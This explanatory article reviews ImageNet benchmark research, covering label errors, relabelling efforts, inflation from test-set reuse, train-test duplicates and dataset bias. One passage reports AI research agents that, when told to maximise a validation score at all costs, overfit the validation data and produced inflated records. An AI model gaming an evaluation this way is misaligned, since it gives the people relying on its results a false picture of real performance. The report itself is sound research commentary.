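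## Has accuracy on ImageNet reached its ceiling?

A model that gives only correct answers may be unable to reach 5% error on ImageNet, although forecasts of the compute needed to get there assume that a better model can. The most thorough check of the 50,000 validation images, published in August 2026, found that about 12% of their labels are wrong, so a model that always answered correctly would match at most about 88% of them. The best models match about 91%, probably because they have learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. Small differences in top-1 accuracy are now a poor guide to which of these models is better.

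### The record since 2012

The table lists top-1 accuracy for some of the strongest models of their time. The scores up to 2019 come from a comparison by Beyer and colleagues, and the later ones from Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*

| Year | Model | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.4 |
| 2014 | VGG-16 | 71.6 |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 78.2 |
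| 2018 | ResNeXt-101, pretrained on Instagram photographs | 85.4 |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 88.4 |
| 2021 | ViT-G/14 | 90.5 |
| 2022 | Greedy Soups | 90.9 |
| 2022 | CoCa | 91.0 |

AlexNet's 56.4% is the score of a single network. The team's averaged contest entry got about 63%.

Accuracy rose by 22 points in the three years from AlexNet to ResNet-152, and by 13 points in the next seven. The two models from 2022 differ in accuracy by less than the margin of error. The record appears to have hardly moved since. In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues still used EVA-02, a vision transformer, as the best model on the leaderboard of timm, a popular library of downloadable models. It scored 91.3% on the original labels after they removed images that show none of the 1,000 classes and merged classes with the same meaning.

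### How well do people do?

The best-known human top-5 error, 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the 1,000 class names, with 13 example photographs for each class. The annotator practised on 500 images, then picked five classes for each of 1,500 others, at roughly one image a minute. GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner, had an error of 6.8% on the same 1,500 images. A second annotator practised on only 100 images and had an error of 12.0% on 258. Almost half of that person's mistakes came from not thinking of the right class.

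The first annotator and GoogLeNet made different mistakes. About 37% of the annotator's errors came from confusing similar animals, such as dog breeds, compared with 7% of GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet often missed small or thin objects, which the annotator never did.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper from February 2015, reported the first error below 5.1%, the score of one human annotator. The paper warned that this did not show that machines recognise objects better than people in general. By the end of that year, ResNet had reduced the error to 3.57%, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* notes that people sometimes call such results "super-human". The annotator's score, based on 1,500 images, has a margin of error of about one point either way, so a program needed an error clearly below 4% to beat even this one person convincingly.

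Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, compared people and models more carefully over about a year. Five of the researchers trained themselves on 3,000 validation images, wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a dog-show judge. Each then labelled 1,000 other validation images. The team scored people and models by multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as right if it names any class present in the image.

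The five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best model of the time scored 95.5%. Three of the five had helped decide which labels were correct, then waited at least six months before taking the test. The top score came from one of the two who had never seen the test images. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% and the best model scored 95%.

Models have since caught up. Vasudevan and colleagues rescored the best person on a corrected version of the same labels in 2022 and compared the result with Greedy Soups:

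| Classes | Best person (%) | Greedy Soups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.4 | 98.6 |
| Animals and other organisms | 95.4 | 98.4 |
| Objects | 99.0 | 98.8 |

On 1,000 images, the model makes 14 mistakes overall, compared with 26 for a person. The model's lead comes entirely from images of living things, where a person has to memorise species and breeds.

### How the labels go wrong

Each ImageNet image has one label, even when it shows several objects. Shankar and colleagues show a photograph of a wedding party labeled "picket fence". The fence is in the background, and the gown, suit and bow tie in front of it each have their own ImageNet class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that in nearly a third of images with several objects, the label does not name the object people consider the main one.

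The organisers avoided picking both a class and its WordNet ancestor, but some ImageNet classes still overlap. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, and an African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker". WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the photographs in that class show sunglasses, which also have their own class. In 2024 Kisel and colleagues found 151 classes with problems like these. An image-text model scored 73.5% on them and 86.6% on the rest.

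Workers saw only the label suggested by the search, with no alternatives to compare, so a feather boa could pass as a "quill" and a school bus as a "passenger car". The class "tiger cat" is meant for striped house cats but also contains many tigers. Labels for wild animals are especially unreliable. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) notes that the ImageNet team consulted no wildlife experts, although more than a quarter of the images show wild animals. When an expert checked four classes from the weasel family for Kisel and colleagues, only 44% of the "weasel" labels and 32% of the "polecat" labels were right. Of the 50 validation images for "black-footed ferret", one showed that species and 40 showed domestic ferrets.

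Some faults affect the validation images more than the training images. The training images for "canoe" mostly show canoes, but every validation image shows a kayak, which has no class of its own. An image-text model classified 48% of these validation images correctly with the class name "canoe" and 100% when Kisel and colleagues changed the name to "kayak".

Another 797 validation images appear in the training set, each with a different label, so a model that remembers the training label will get them wrong. The ImageNet team had removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. Leaving out these 797 images raised the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, an ordinary ImageNet model, from 85.6% to 86.5%.

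### Correcting the validation labels

Beyer and colleagues made the first of these large corrections in 2020. They used a varied set of models to propose labels, and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 images, five crowd workers judged whether each proposed class was present. In the end, 46,837 images had at least one label, and the team dropped the other 3,163, which had none.

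A model that reproduced the original ImageNet label every time would score only 90.0% on the new labels, and two models from 2019 already scored 90.5%. Each extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but with only 0.51 among the stronger half. About half of the recent gains on the original labels therefore did not reflect better recognition of what is in the picture.

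Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag 5,440 validation images whose label conflicted with a model's prediction. Five crowd workers reviewed each image, and they rejected the original label for 2,916, or 5.8% of the validation set. Experts later found problems in 16% of a sample of unflagged images, which puts the total share of validation images with label problems closer to 20%. More than half of the problem images in that sample had a second label that was also valid.

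Correcting or removing the wrong labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on the whole validation set. On the mislabelled images alone, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning the patterns in ImageNet's labelling errors. They estimate that ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 overall if mislabelled images made up 9% of the validation set instead of 2.9%.

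The method used to select the images probably exaggerates this reversal. Predictions from a ResNet-50 flagged the images, and an image entered the comparison only if workers preferred the suggested label to the original one. This favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and perhaps its close relative ResNet-18.

Vasudevan and colleagues manually reviewed the mistakes of a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. The model appeared to make 676 mistakes when scored on the multi-label annotations from Shankar and colleagues, which cover 20,000 images. A panel of five reviewers found that 298 of these, or 44%, were correct answers, unclear cases or faulty labels. For example, the model had labelled a plain yellow car a taxi, and the panel confirmed this by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up its taxis. After the review,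 the model's multi-label accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

Reviewing only a model's apparent mistakes can raise its score but not lower it, because nobody checks the images where the model and the label agree on a wrong answer.

The published label corrections also disagree with one another. Kisel and colleagues compared them in 2024 and found that 57% of the validation images had been reviewed in more than one study, but the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the validation set. Each team had interpreted vague classes in its own way.

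### Relabelling all 50,000 images

Volkov and colleagues therefore relabelled the images from scratch. They trained seven annotators and gave them related classes in groups so that they could compare similar ones. The annotators studied the photographs in each class and wrote a working definition before labelling anything. They then used suggestions from several models to draw a box around every object from the 1,000 classes that a person would notice at once. They traced one photograph of a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder".

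They found that:

- **About 12% of the original labels are wrong.** This includes 4,150 images that show some other ImageNet class and 1,886 that show none of the 1,000 classes.
- **33.3% of the images have more than one valid label.** Earlier estimates ranged from 11% to 22%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their first instructions, which asked annotators to label every object they could find.
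- **3.8% of the images have no valid label.** These are the 1,886 images above.

The original label is among the valid ones for 43,964 images, or 87.9%. A model that gave only valid answers could therefore score at most 87.9% on the original labels. If it chose at random among the valid classes when there were several, it would score at most about 73%. CoCa's 91.0% is above both limits.

The annotators were not experts on animals, and some of the labels they rejected may be right. But about a quarter of the rejected labels would have to be right for a model that gave only valid answers to score 91%.

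### Why the new labels help some models and not others

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on both sets of labels, leaving out the images with no valid label. The last column of the table covers the 2,763 images that have exactly one valid label, different from the original:

| Model | Type | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) | New labels, where the original is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
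| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5 | 77.6 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5 | 74.9 | 45.9 |
| SigLIP2-g | Image-text model, zero-shot | 86.7 | 89.0 | 42.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 89.8 | 90.5 | 36.3 |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3 | 91.4 | 35.6 |

GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points, while EVA-02 gained almost nothing. EVA-02's higher starting point does not explain the difference, because relative to where each model started, GPT-5.4's error fell by about a fifth and EVA-02's by less than 1%.

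Under the new labels, a model gains credit for correct answers that used to count as wrong and loses credit for matching a wrong label. For EVA-02, the two effects cancelled out. Its scores on the groups of images imply that it gave the rejected original label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images where the annotators had replaced it. Some of these errors may be confusions between similar species, but EVA-02 also trained on labels from the same process as the original ones. The models that had not trained on those labels did better than EVA-02 on images with a wrong original label, although they did worse on the rest. The most likely explanation is that a model trained on ImageNet's labels learns their mistakes as well as the classes.

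The annotators may also have favoured the multimodal models, because they could see suggestions from such models during the second round of checks, which was still under way when the paper appeared. Volkov and colleagues hid which model made each suggestion but acknowledge that the suggestions could still influence the annotators.

Even on the new labels, GPT-5.4 is almost 14 points behind EVA-02, and part of that gap comes from the way the test works. A multimodal language model answers in free text, so researchers have to match its answer to one of the 1,000 classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared several ways of doing this on 625 of the classes, leaving out most wild animals. The table gives accuracy on the original labels:

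| How the model answers | GPT-4o (%) | LLaVA-OneVision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks from a list of all the classes; any other answer is wrong | 75.4 | 43.4 |
| Same, but the nearest class name replaces any answer not on the list | 76.4 | 52.7 |
| Names the object freely; the nearest class name counts as its answer | 70.9 | 62.0 |

LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available model, gave answers that were not on the list for 27% of the images. Earlier studies that counted such answers as mistakes therefore understated what some models could recognise. Multiple-choice tests, by contrast, overstate what models can recognise. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when choosing between the original label and three random classes, but 90.7% when the three alternatives were easy to confuse with that label.

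Volkov and colleagues used free-form answers for all the multimodal language models they tested. This method lowered GPT-4o's score by more than five points compared with the best method, so it may have lowered GPT-5.4's score too.

These models are already good enough to help correct the labels. Annotators re-examined images where GPT-4o had disagreed with their new labels, without knowing which answer came from the model. In about half of these cases, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own.

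### Does a score above 90% mean that vision is solved?

Multi-label scores of 97% or 98% understate the remaining problems. A model gets credit for naming any one of the valid classes, so many answers count as correct for a photograph of a cluttered desk. The model can miss the largest object and still get full credit for naming a smaller one.

Volkov and colleagues used their boxes to build a stricter test of 38,628 crops, each containing exactly one labelled object and as much of its surroundings as possible. EVA-02 scored 77.8% on the crops, compared with 91.4% on whole images, and the best model they tested on the crops scored 78.9%. Part of the drop comes from lost context and changed framing, so it does not measure how often the models had been naming the wrong object. But the crops leave much more room to tell models apart than the few points that remain on the original test.

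The models are also less accurate on unusual versions of familiar things. On images with one valid label, EVA-02 scored 91.5% overall and 87.3% when the object was a toy, drawing or other imitation. EfficientNetV2's accuracy on imitations was almost 10 points below its average.

Many of the remaining mistakes are obvious to a person. Vasudevan and colleagues judged 41% of the 378 real mistakes they found to be major, such as taking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. They collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made a major mistake. Most models from AlexNet to the ResNets got 10 to 25 of them right, and a version of CoCa that had not been used to choose the images got 42 right. The sample is small and biased against models that resemble the four used to choose it. But CoCa's lead over older models suggests that vision models were still improving in 2022, when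 top-1 accuracy had almost stopped rising.

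## Has reuse of the same test set inflated the scores?

Researchers have scored models on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images for more than a decade. They publish the models that do well and drop the ones that do badly, so a published model may owe part of its score to being selected on those images. The evidence suggests that this selection has added at most a few points to ImageNet scores, probably less, and has hardly changed which models score best.

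### How choosing by score leaks information

Any score on a finite test depends partly on luck. A model that would get 80% of all such photographs right will typically score about 0.2 points above or below that on a test of 50,000. A researcher who tests many versions and keeps the best tends to pick one that was both good and lucky. The next round of changes starts from that version, so the luck can build up even though nobody has trained on a test image.

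How much reuse can inflate scores depends on whether the researcher picks the models before seeing any scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for each case, leaving out constant factors. For k models fixed in advance and n test images, the largest gap between a model's score and its true accuracy is of order √(log k / n), or about 1 point with 1,000 models and 50,000 images. If the choice of each model can depend on earlier scores, the gap can in the worst case be of order √(k/n), or about 14 points for the same numbers.

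Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random on a test of 50,000 images with two classes. The luckiest will score about 50.7%, so a researcher who reports that program overstates its accuracy by 0.7 points. The researcher can inflate the score further by reversing the answers of every program that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote of all 1,000 on each image. Almost every program then agrees with the true labels slightly more often than not. The random errors largely cancel and the slight agreements add up, so the vote scores about 54.5% on the test, but it is still right only half the time on new images.

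### The Baidu case

A team from the Chinese search company Baidu got around the ImageNet contest's limit of two submissions a week in 2015. It had claimed a top-5 error of 4.58% on the hidden test images, just ahead of rivals at 4.8% and 4.94%, according to the BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test*. The organisers found that the team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, when a single account would have allowed about 48 submissions. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' results and asked it to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months (ImageNet, 2015).

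The team's leader, Ren Wu, signed an apology for the "mistake". Baidu also called it an honest mistake at first, as Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*, but later dismissed Wu. In an email quoted by AIwire (2015), Wu denied that the team had broken any rules and called the allegation of cheating baseless.

The extra submissions probably helped Baidu only a little, but its lead was also small. At an error of 4.58% on 100,000 test images, luck typically moves a score by about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 equally good models made independent errors, the best would look about 0.18 points better than it is. Baidu led its nearest rival by 0.22 points. Versions of one system make similar errors, so luck would help less. But the team could also use the scores to decide what to try next, which the organisers named as a second unfair advantage.

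No such limit applies to the validation set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) points out that the official training example for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, scores the network on the validation images after every epoch and keeps the best version. The published code for several well-known vision transformers labels these images "test" in its output.

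### A new test set made the old way

Fresh photographs of the same kind would reveal any inflation, because nobody could have tuned a model to them. Recht and colleagues collected some by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could:

1. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr with the original kinds of query, restricted to pictures uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's.
2. They showed the candidates to workers on Mechanical Turk in grids of 48, with the original instructions, and mixed in some of the original validation images. At least ten workers saw each picture.
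3. They computed each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who said that it showed the class.
4. They sampled ten new images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images, then checked the pictures by hand and removed wrong labels.

The result, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. The team scored a wide range of existing models on it, including a method with hand-designed features (Fisher vectors) from before AlexNet. Some of the results were:

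| Model | Original top-1 accuracy (%) | New top-1 accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

Most models lost 11 to 14 points. Chance cannot explain this, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one point. Either the old scores were inflated or the new images are harder.

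By the time researchers designed PNASNet, they had spent years comparing models on the validation images, while AlexNet's designers were among the first to use them. If reuse had inflated the scores, recent models should have lost the most accuracy on new images, and their lead over older models should have shrunk. But AlexNet lost more than PNASNet. Across all the models, accuracy on the new images was close to 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the original images went with about 1.11 points on the new ones.

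Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. To see how much image selection matters, they built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 11.8 points below that on the original test set. It was 3.2 points below when they used only images that at least 70% of the workers had selected, and 2.1 points above when they used the ten most often selected images per class. The choice among correctly labelled photographs therefore changed the average score by up to about 14 points.

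Reuse might still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would change neither the ranking nor the slope. This seems unlikely given how little the test set had been reused before AlexNet, but ImageNetV2 alone cannot rule it out.

### Why the new images were harder

Recht and colleagues had matched the selection frequencies to prevent a difference in difficulty. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found that the matching failed because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how many people would select an image.

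They explain the problem with coins. Someone has a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair ones. To find fair coins that "match" the rigged ones, this person flips every coin ten times and keeps those that land heads each time. About one fair coin in a thousand passes. Both groups then have identical records, but over the next ten flips the fair coins would land heads only about half the time, while the rigged ones would land heads every time.

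Most of the Flickr candidates for ImageNetV2 were worse pictures of their class than the original validation images, which had already passed a strict selection. When a candidate and an original image both got votes from eight workers in ten, the candidate's score was more likely to be too high by chance. ImageNetV2 therefore contains pictures that are less clear than their votes suggested.

Engstrom and colleagues tested this by showing each image to 40 new workers. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 73% for the new images and 71% for the originals. Engstrom and colleagues measured 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the originals, so the new images were less recognisable. They also repeated the original matching with only five of the ten votes per image. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisy votes were the cause.

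They then reweighted the ImageNetV2 results so that the selection frequencies actually matched. Using the 40 votes directly shrank the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 votes are still a noisy measure, and a statistical model that allowed for this noise reduced the drop to 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5. The team thinks other flaws in the procedure, such as differences between workers in how readily they select any picture, might explain more of the drop.

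This correction strengthens the case against inflation in one respect and weakens it in another. Any inflation shared by all the models can now be at most the remaining 3.6 points, where before it could have been as large as 12. But the slope also fell, from 1.13 in their analysis to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so the newer models now do about as well as expected on new images, not better. A slope of 0.92 is still within the margin, and at that slope about 2 of the 26 points between AlexNet and PNASNet would not carry over to new images.

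### Tests without a change of images

A cleaner experiment randomly splits one collection into a part that people reuse and a part they never see, so that neither is harder. Kaggle, the contest website that took over the ImageNet competition, does this routinely. Contestants submit answers for all the test examples, but during the contest they see their scores on the public part only. Their scores on the private part decide the winner.

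Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between the two scores was mostly within 2 points, and it was positive about as often as negative. The scores were almost identical even in the most popular of these contests, which drew more than 35,000 submissions.

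Overfitting should be worst among the best submissions, so the team also looked at the top 10% separately. In one of the four largest contests, their public scores were about one point too high, and in another they were too low by a similar amount. In most of the four, a finer statistical test showed more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so there was probably some overfitting, but not much.

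Five accuracy contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. The other four had very little independent test data, such as a public part of 90 examples or recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, and ImageNet's validation set has 50,000. But contests usually last only a few months, so this evidence does not cover a decade of reuse.

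In October 2026, Fregonara and colleagues directly measured how much tuning on the test set inflates scores. For each of eight networks, they drew 30 random splits of the CIFAR-10 photographs and trained the network with 30 random settings on each split. They then compared the test accuracy of the setting with the best validation score with that of the setting with the best test score. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, about half the normal variation between runs. On three language tasks with only a few thousand examples each, it added 0.2 to 2.8 points.

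The team ran the same experiment on five tasks with eight models each. When they tuned every model on the test set, only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the rankings. When they tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on separate validation data, the ranking changed for 18 of the 40 models. Comparing published ImageNet scores is therefore reasonable if everyone tunes on ImageNet's validation images, which serve as the test set in most papers, but a researcher who avoids doing so is at a disadvantage.

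The experiment did not include ImageNet, and trying 30 random settings is a much weaker form of reuse than thousands of researchers building on each other's results. The experiment does give a good estimate of how much one ordinary round of tuning inflates the score.

### Why the damage is so small

The worst case of √(k/n) requires someone to exploit the scores as efficiently as the voting scheme above. Several features of normal research seem to prevent this.

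Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. If a test set happens to overstate one model's accuracy, it will overstate a similar model's by nearly the same amount, so testing the second model adds little chance of a lucky score. For models fixed in advance with 75.6% accuracy, an exact version of the standard calculation shows that 257,397 can be tested before the risk that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. Similarity also helps when researchers choose models adaptively, but the guarantee then depends on the variety of models they might have tried.

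ImageNet's 1,000 classes also limit inflation from test set reuse. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one in a two-class test but leaves 999 possibilities on ImageNet. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the number of scores needed for a given inflation grows, in the worst case, at least in proportion to the number of classes. They also deliberately tried to inflate a model's score on the ImageNet validation set. They took a model with about 75% accuracy, concentrated on the classes it ranked most likely for each image, and combined many variations of its answers according to their scores. Their best attack, which a researcher is unlikely to carry out by accident, gained about 3 points after 5,000 scores, where √(k/n) would allow about 32.

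Another explanation, from Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, is that researchers focus mainly on new records. Other scores then have little influence on what anyone tries next, and much less information about the test set leaks out. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI agents that do machine-learning research. On eight tasks, including ImageNet, an agent that learned only whether each attempt had set a new record did at least as well as an agent that received the full scores. Their formula for this kind of feedback implies that after 50 attempts with seven records on 50,000 images, the best score is inflated by at most about 1.5 points, with 95% confidence across all the records.

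The same study suggests that successful methods are simple to describe. A second agent summarised the first one's best method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a third agent, which had never seen the validation scores, rebuilt the model from that summary and the training data. With 32 tokens, the rebuilt model largely matched the original's performance. A message that short has little room for details of particular test images, so most of the gain must have come from methods that also work on new data.

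The agents could overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. In 38 of the 102 times an agent set a new record, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. These gains disappeared when another agent tried to rebuild the models from short summaries.

The protection that record-chasing provides may be weaker for newer benchmarks that report many scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that when users can weight several criteria as they like, many more models can be "the best" at something, and each new best reveals a little about the test data. In their attacks on four language-model benchmarks that combine several tasks, an attacker who saw only new records in the overall score could open a gap of about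 4 points between reused and fresh data. The gap could reach about 8 points if the attacker saw the task scores of every model that no earlier model had beaten on all tasks. These attacks were deliberate, and the paper leaves open how often ordinary research has this problem. ImageNet's single accuracy score is safer, but vision researchers now often report results on dozens of tests, as DataComp does.

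### Copies of test images in the training data

Test photographs can also leak into the training data. A network that has trained on a test photograph may remember its label, which can raise its score without improving its recognition. ImageNet's photographs came from the web, so any large web collection may contain some of them.

Sun and colleagues searched for near-duplicates in their study of JFT-300M. Of the 50,000 validation images, 890 had a near-duplicate in ImageNet's own training set and 5,536, or 11%, had one in JFT-300M. The results hardly changed when the team left the duplicates out, although classifying all 5,536 correctly from memory would have raised the pretrained network's accuracy by about 2.5 points, more than the 1.7 points it gained from the extra images. The network had little opportunity to memorise the ImageNet answers because it was trained on each JFT image only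 four times, with often-wrong labels from a different list of classes.

In 2024, Kisel and colleagues checked possible matches in ImageNet by hand and found 269 validation images that closely matched 400 training images, such as two slightly different views of the same dam. Removing the matches had almost no effect on the accuracy of an image-text model or of EfficientNet.

Overlap can be far worse in small specialist datasets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (October 2026) examined public collections of brain scans used to test tumour classifiers. In one collection, 28.8% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. In another, 65.7% did, and 22.3% of the test images were exact copies of training images.

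Checks on web-scale data are patchier. DataComp's organisers removed near-duplicates of their test images. *FineVision* (2025), which introduces a large open training set for vision-language models, compares every training image with the images in 66 public tests and flags those above a similarity threshold. The published dataset still includes the flagged images, because two pictures can look alike without the training example giving away the test answer. Anyone who trains on it has to decide whether to remove them.

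Outsiders cannot run such checks on private collections, including the later versions of JFT and the 100 billion pairs that Wang and colleagues used. ImageNetV2 is not a reliable substitute for these checks, because its photographs also came from Flickr and have been public since 2019, so a recent web crawl may contain them too.

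## Do gains on ImageNet carry over to other images?

A model that does better on ImageNet usually also does better on other photographs of everyday things, although its accuracy there is lower. On specialist images, such as photographs of retinas or diseased leaves, a better ImageNet model often brings no measurable gain. ImageNet's training and validation photographs came from the same kinds of web search, so a model can learn regularities that hold in both sets but not elsewhere. ImageNetV2 was a poor test for such regularities because Recht and colleagues deliberately repeated the original collection procedure. Test-set reuse has little to do with the weaker results on other images.

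### Telling datasets apart

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 popular datasets a photograph came from. Trained on 1,000 images from each, it was right 39% of the time, where guessing would be right 8% of the time. With only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Side views were especially common among the Caltech 101 cars, for example, and racing cars were especially common in ImageNet.

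They then trained classifiers to find cars using one dataset and tested them on others. The table gives average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them:

| Trained on | Tested on the same dataset | Average over the five others |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
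| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| **Average** | **53.4** | **27.5** |

Some of these drops come from differences in difficulty between the test sets. Comparing classifiers on the same test images avoids this problem. On ImageNet's car pictures, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4, while those trained on the other datasets averaged 29.4. On PASCAL's pictures, however, the ImageNet classifier did slightly better than the one trained on PASCAL, so the classifier trained on the same dataset as the test images did not always score highest.

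Torralba and Efros also estimated how much a training image from one dataset is worth on another. For detecting cars in PASCAL, one LabelMe car was worth about 0.26 PASCAL cars, and one ImageNet car about 0.40. They estimated that a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL cars would need about ten times as many PASCAL cars, or 50,000 LabelMe cars, to score ten points higher. The number of images on a learning curve therefore means little unless we know which dataset they came from.

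They traced the differences to how the pictures were collected and labeled. Keyword searches return particular kinds of picture, and photographers take similar views, so almost every mug in Google's image search had its handle on the right. Annotators also set the boundaries between classes differently, and each dataset uses different pictures that do not show the object.

Much larger datasets still have this problem. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the cross-dataset test with self-supervised models and six modern collections, including ImageNet, LAION and DataComp. For every collection, the model trained on it had the lowest loss on its held-out images. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) altered images to keep only some kinds of information and found that large datasets differ especially in subject matter and object shape.

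### How a habit becomes a cue

Training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, even one that isn't part of the object. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, gives the example of a model trained on pictures of camels only on sand and cows only on grass. It does well on similar pictures but gets confused by a cow on sand. Borji also cites experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, which found that convolutional networks rely more on texture, while people rely more on shape.

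Models differ in how much they depend on the background. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) replaced the background of its test pictures with plain grey. Most models got worse, but the strongest ones improved, so the background had been hurting their performance.

Such cues may be unusually reliable in ImageNet's pictures. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, point to how the pictures were chosen. Workers looked at each one before accepting it, which favours typical views of a class. For comparison, Shirali and Hardt built LAIONet by choosing web images from their captions alone. A caption carries much less information than the picture, so this method keeps more of the natural variety. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on LAIONet, though captions that do not match their pictures could also explain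 some of the drop.

### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet*, a test set that removes some of these cues. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their own homes. For each picture, a phone app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations and one of three camera angles, and showed the required position with an animated box. A chair could lie on its side in a bathroom, for example. Workers saw no example photographs, because these might have led them to pick typical objects. The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs, in 313 classes. Many of the discarded photographs were pictures of a screen.

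On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six leading models from AlexNet to PNASNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 named 29% of the objects correctly, while seven people who listed the objects in each picture were right about 95% of the time. Retraining ResNet-152's last layer on ObjectNet images, which the dataset's licence normally forbids, raised its accuracy to 39% with eight images per class and 50% with 64.

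Some of the drop came from clutter. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, whereas ObjectNet photographs show parts of a room, and a model may name another object in the room. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and gave the models only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points in Borji's own runs, and by 10 to 15 points compared with the scores Barbu and colleagues had published. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Accuracy was still far below that on ImageNet, and Borji found that many of the images are hard for people too.

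The separate effects of room, rotation and viewpoint are less clear. Barbu and colleagues report that ResNet-152's accuracy differs between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. But they ranked the conditions within each class before averaging over classes. With only about 40 photographs per class in each room, chance alone would produce a gap of more than ten points between the best-ranked and worst-ranked rooms. This ranking does not affect the overall drop on ObjectNet.

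The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy has narrowed considerably since 2019, when it showed no sign of closing. In 2025, Siméoni and colleagues compared several mixtures of training data for DINOv3, and the best gave 87.2% on ImageNet and 72.8% on ObjectNet. This gap of about 14 points is only roughly comparable with the older ones, because the ImageNet score covers all 1,000 classes.

### Accuracy on new images rises in step

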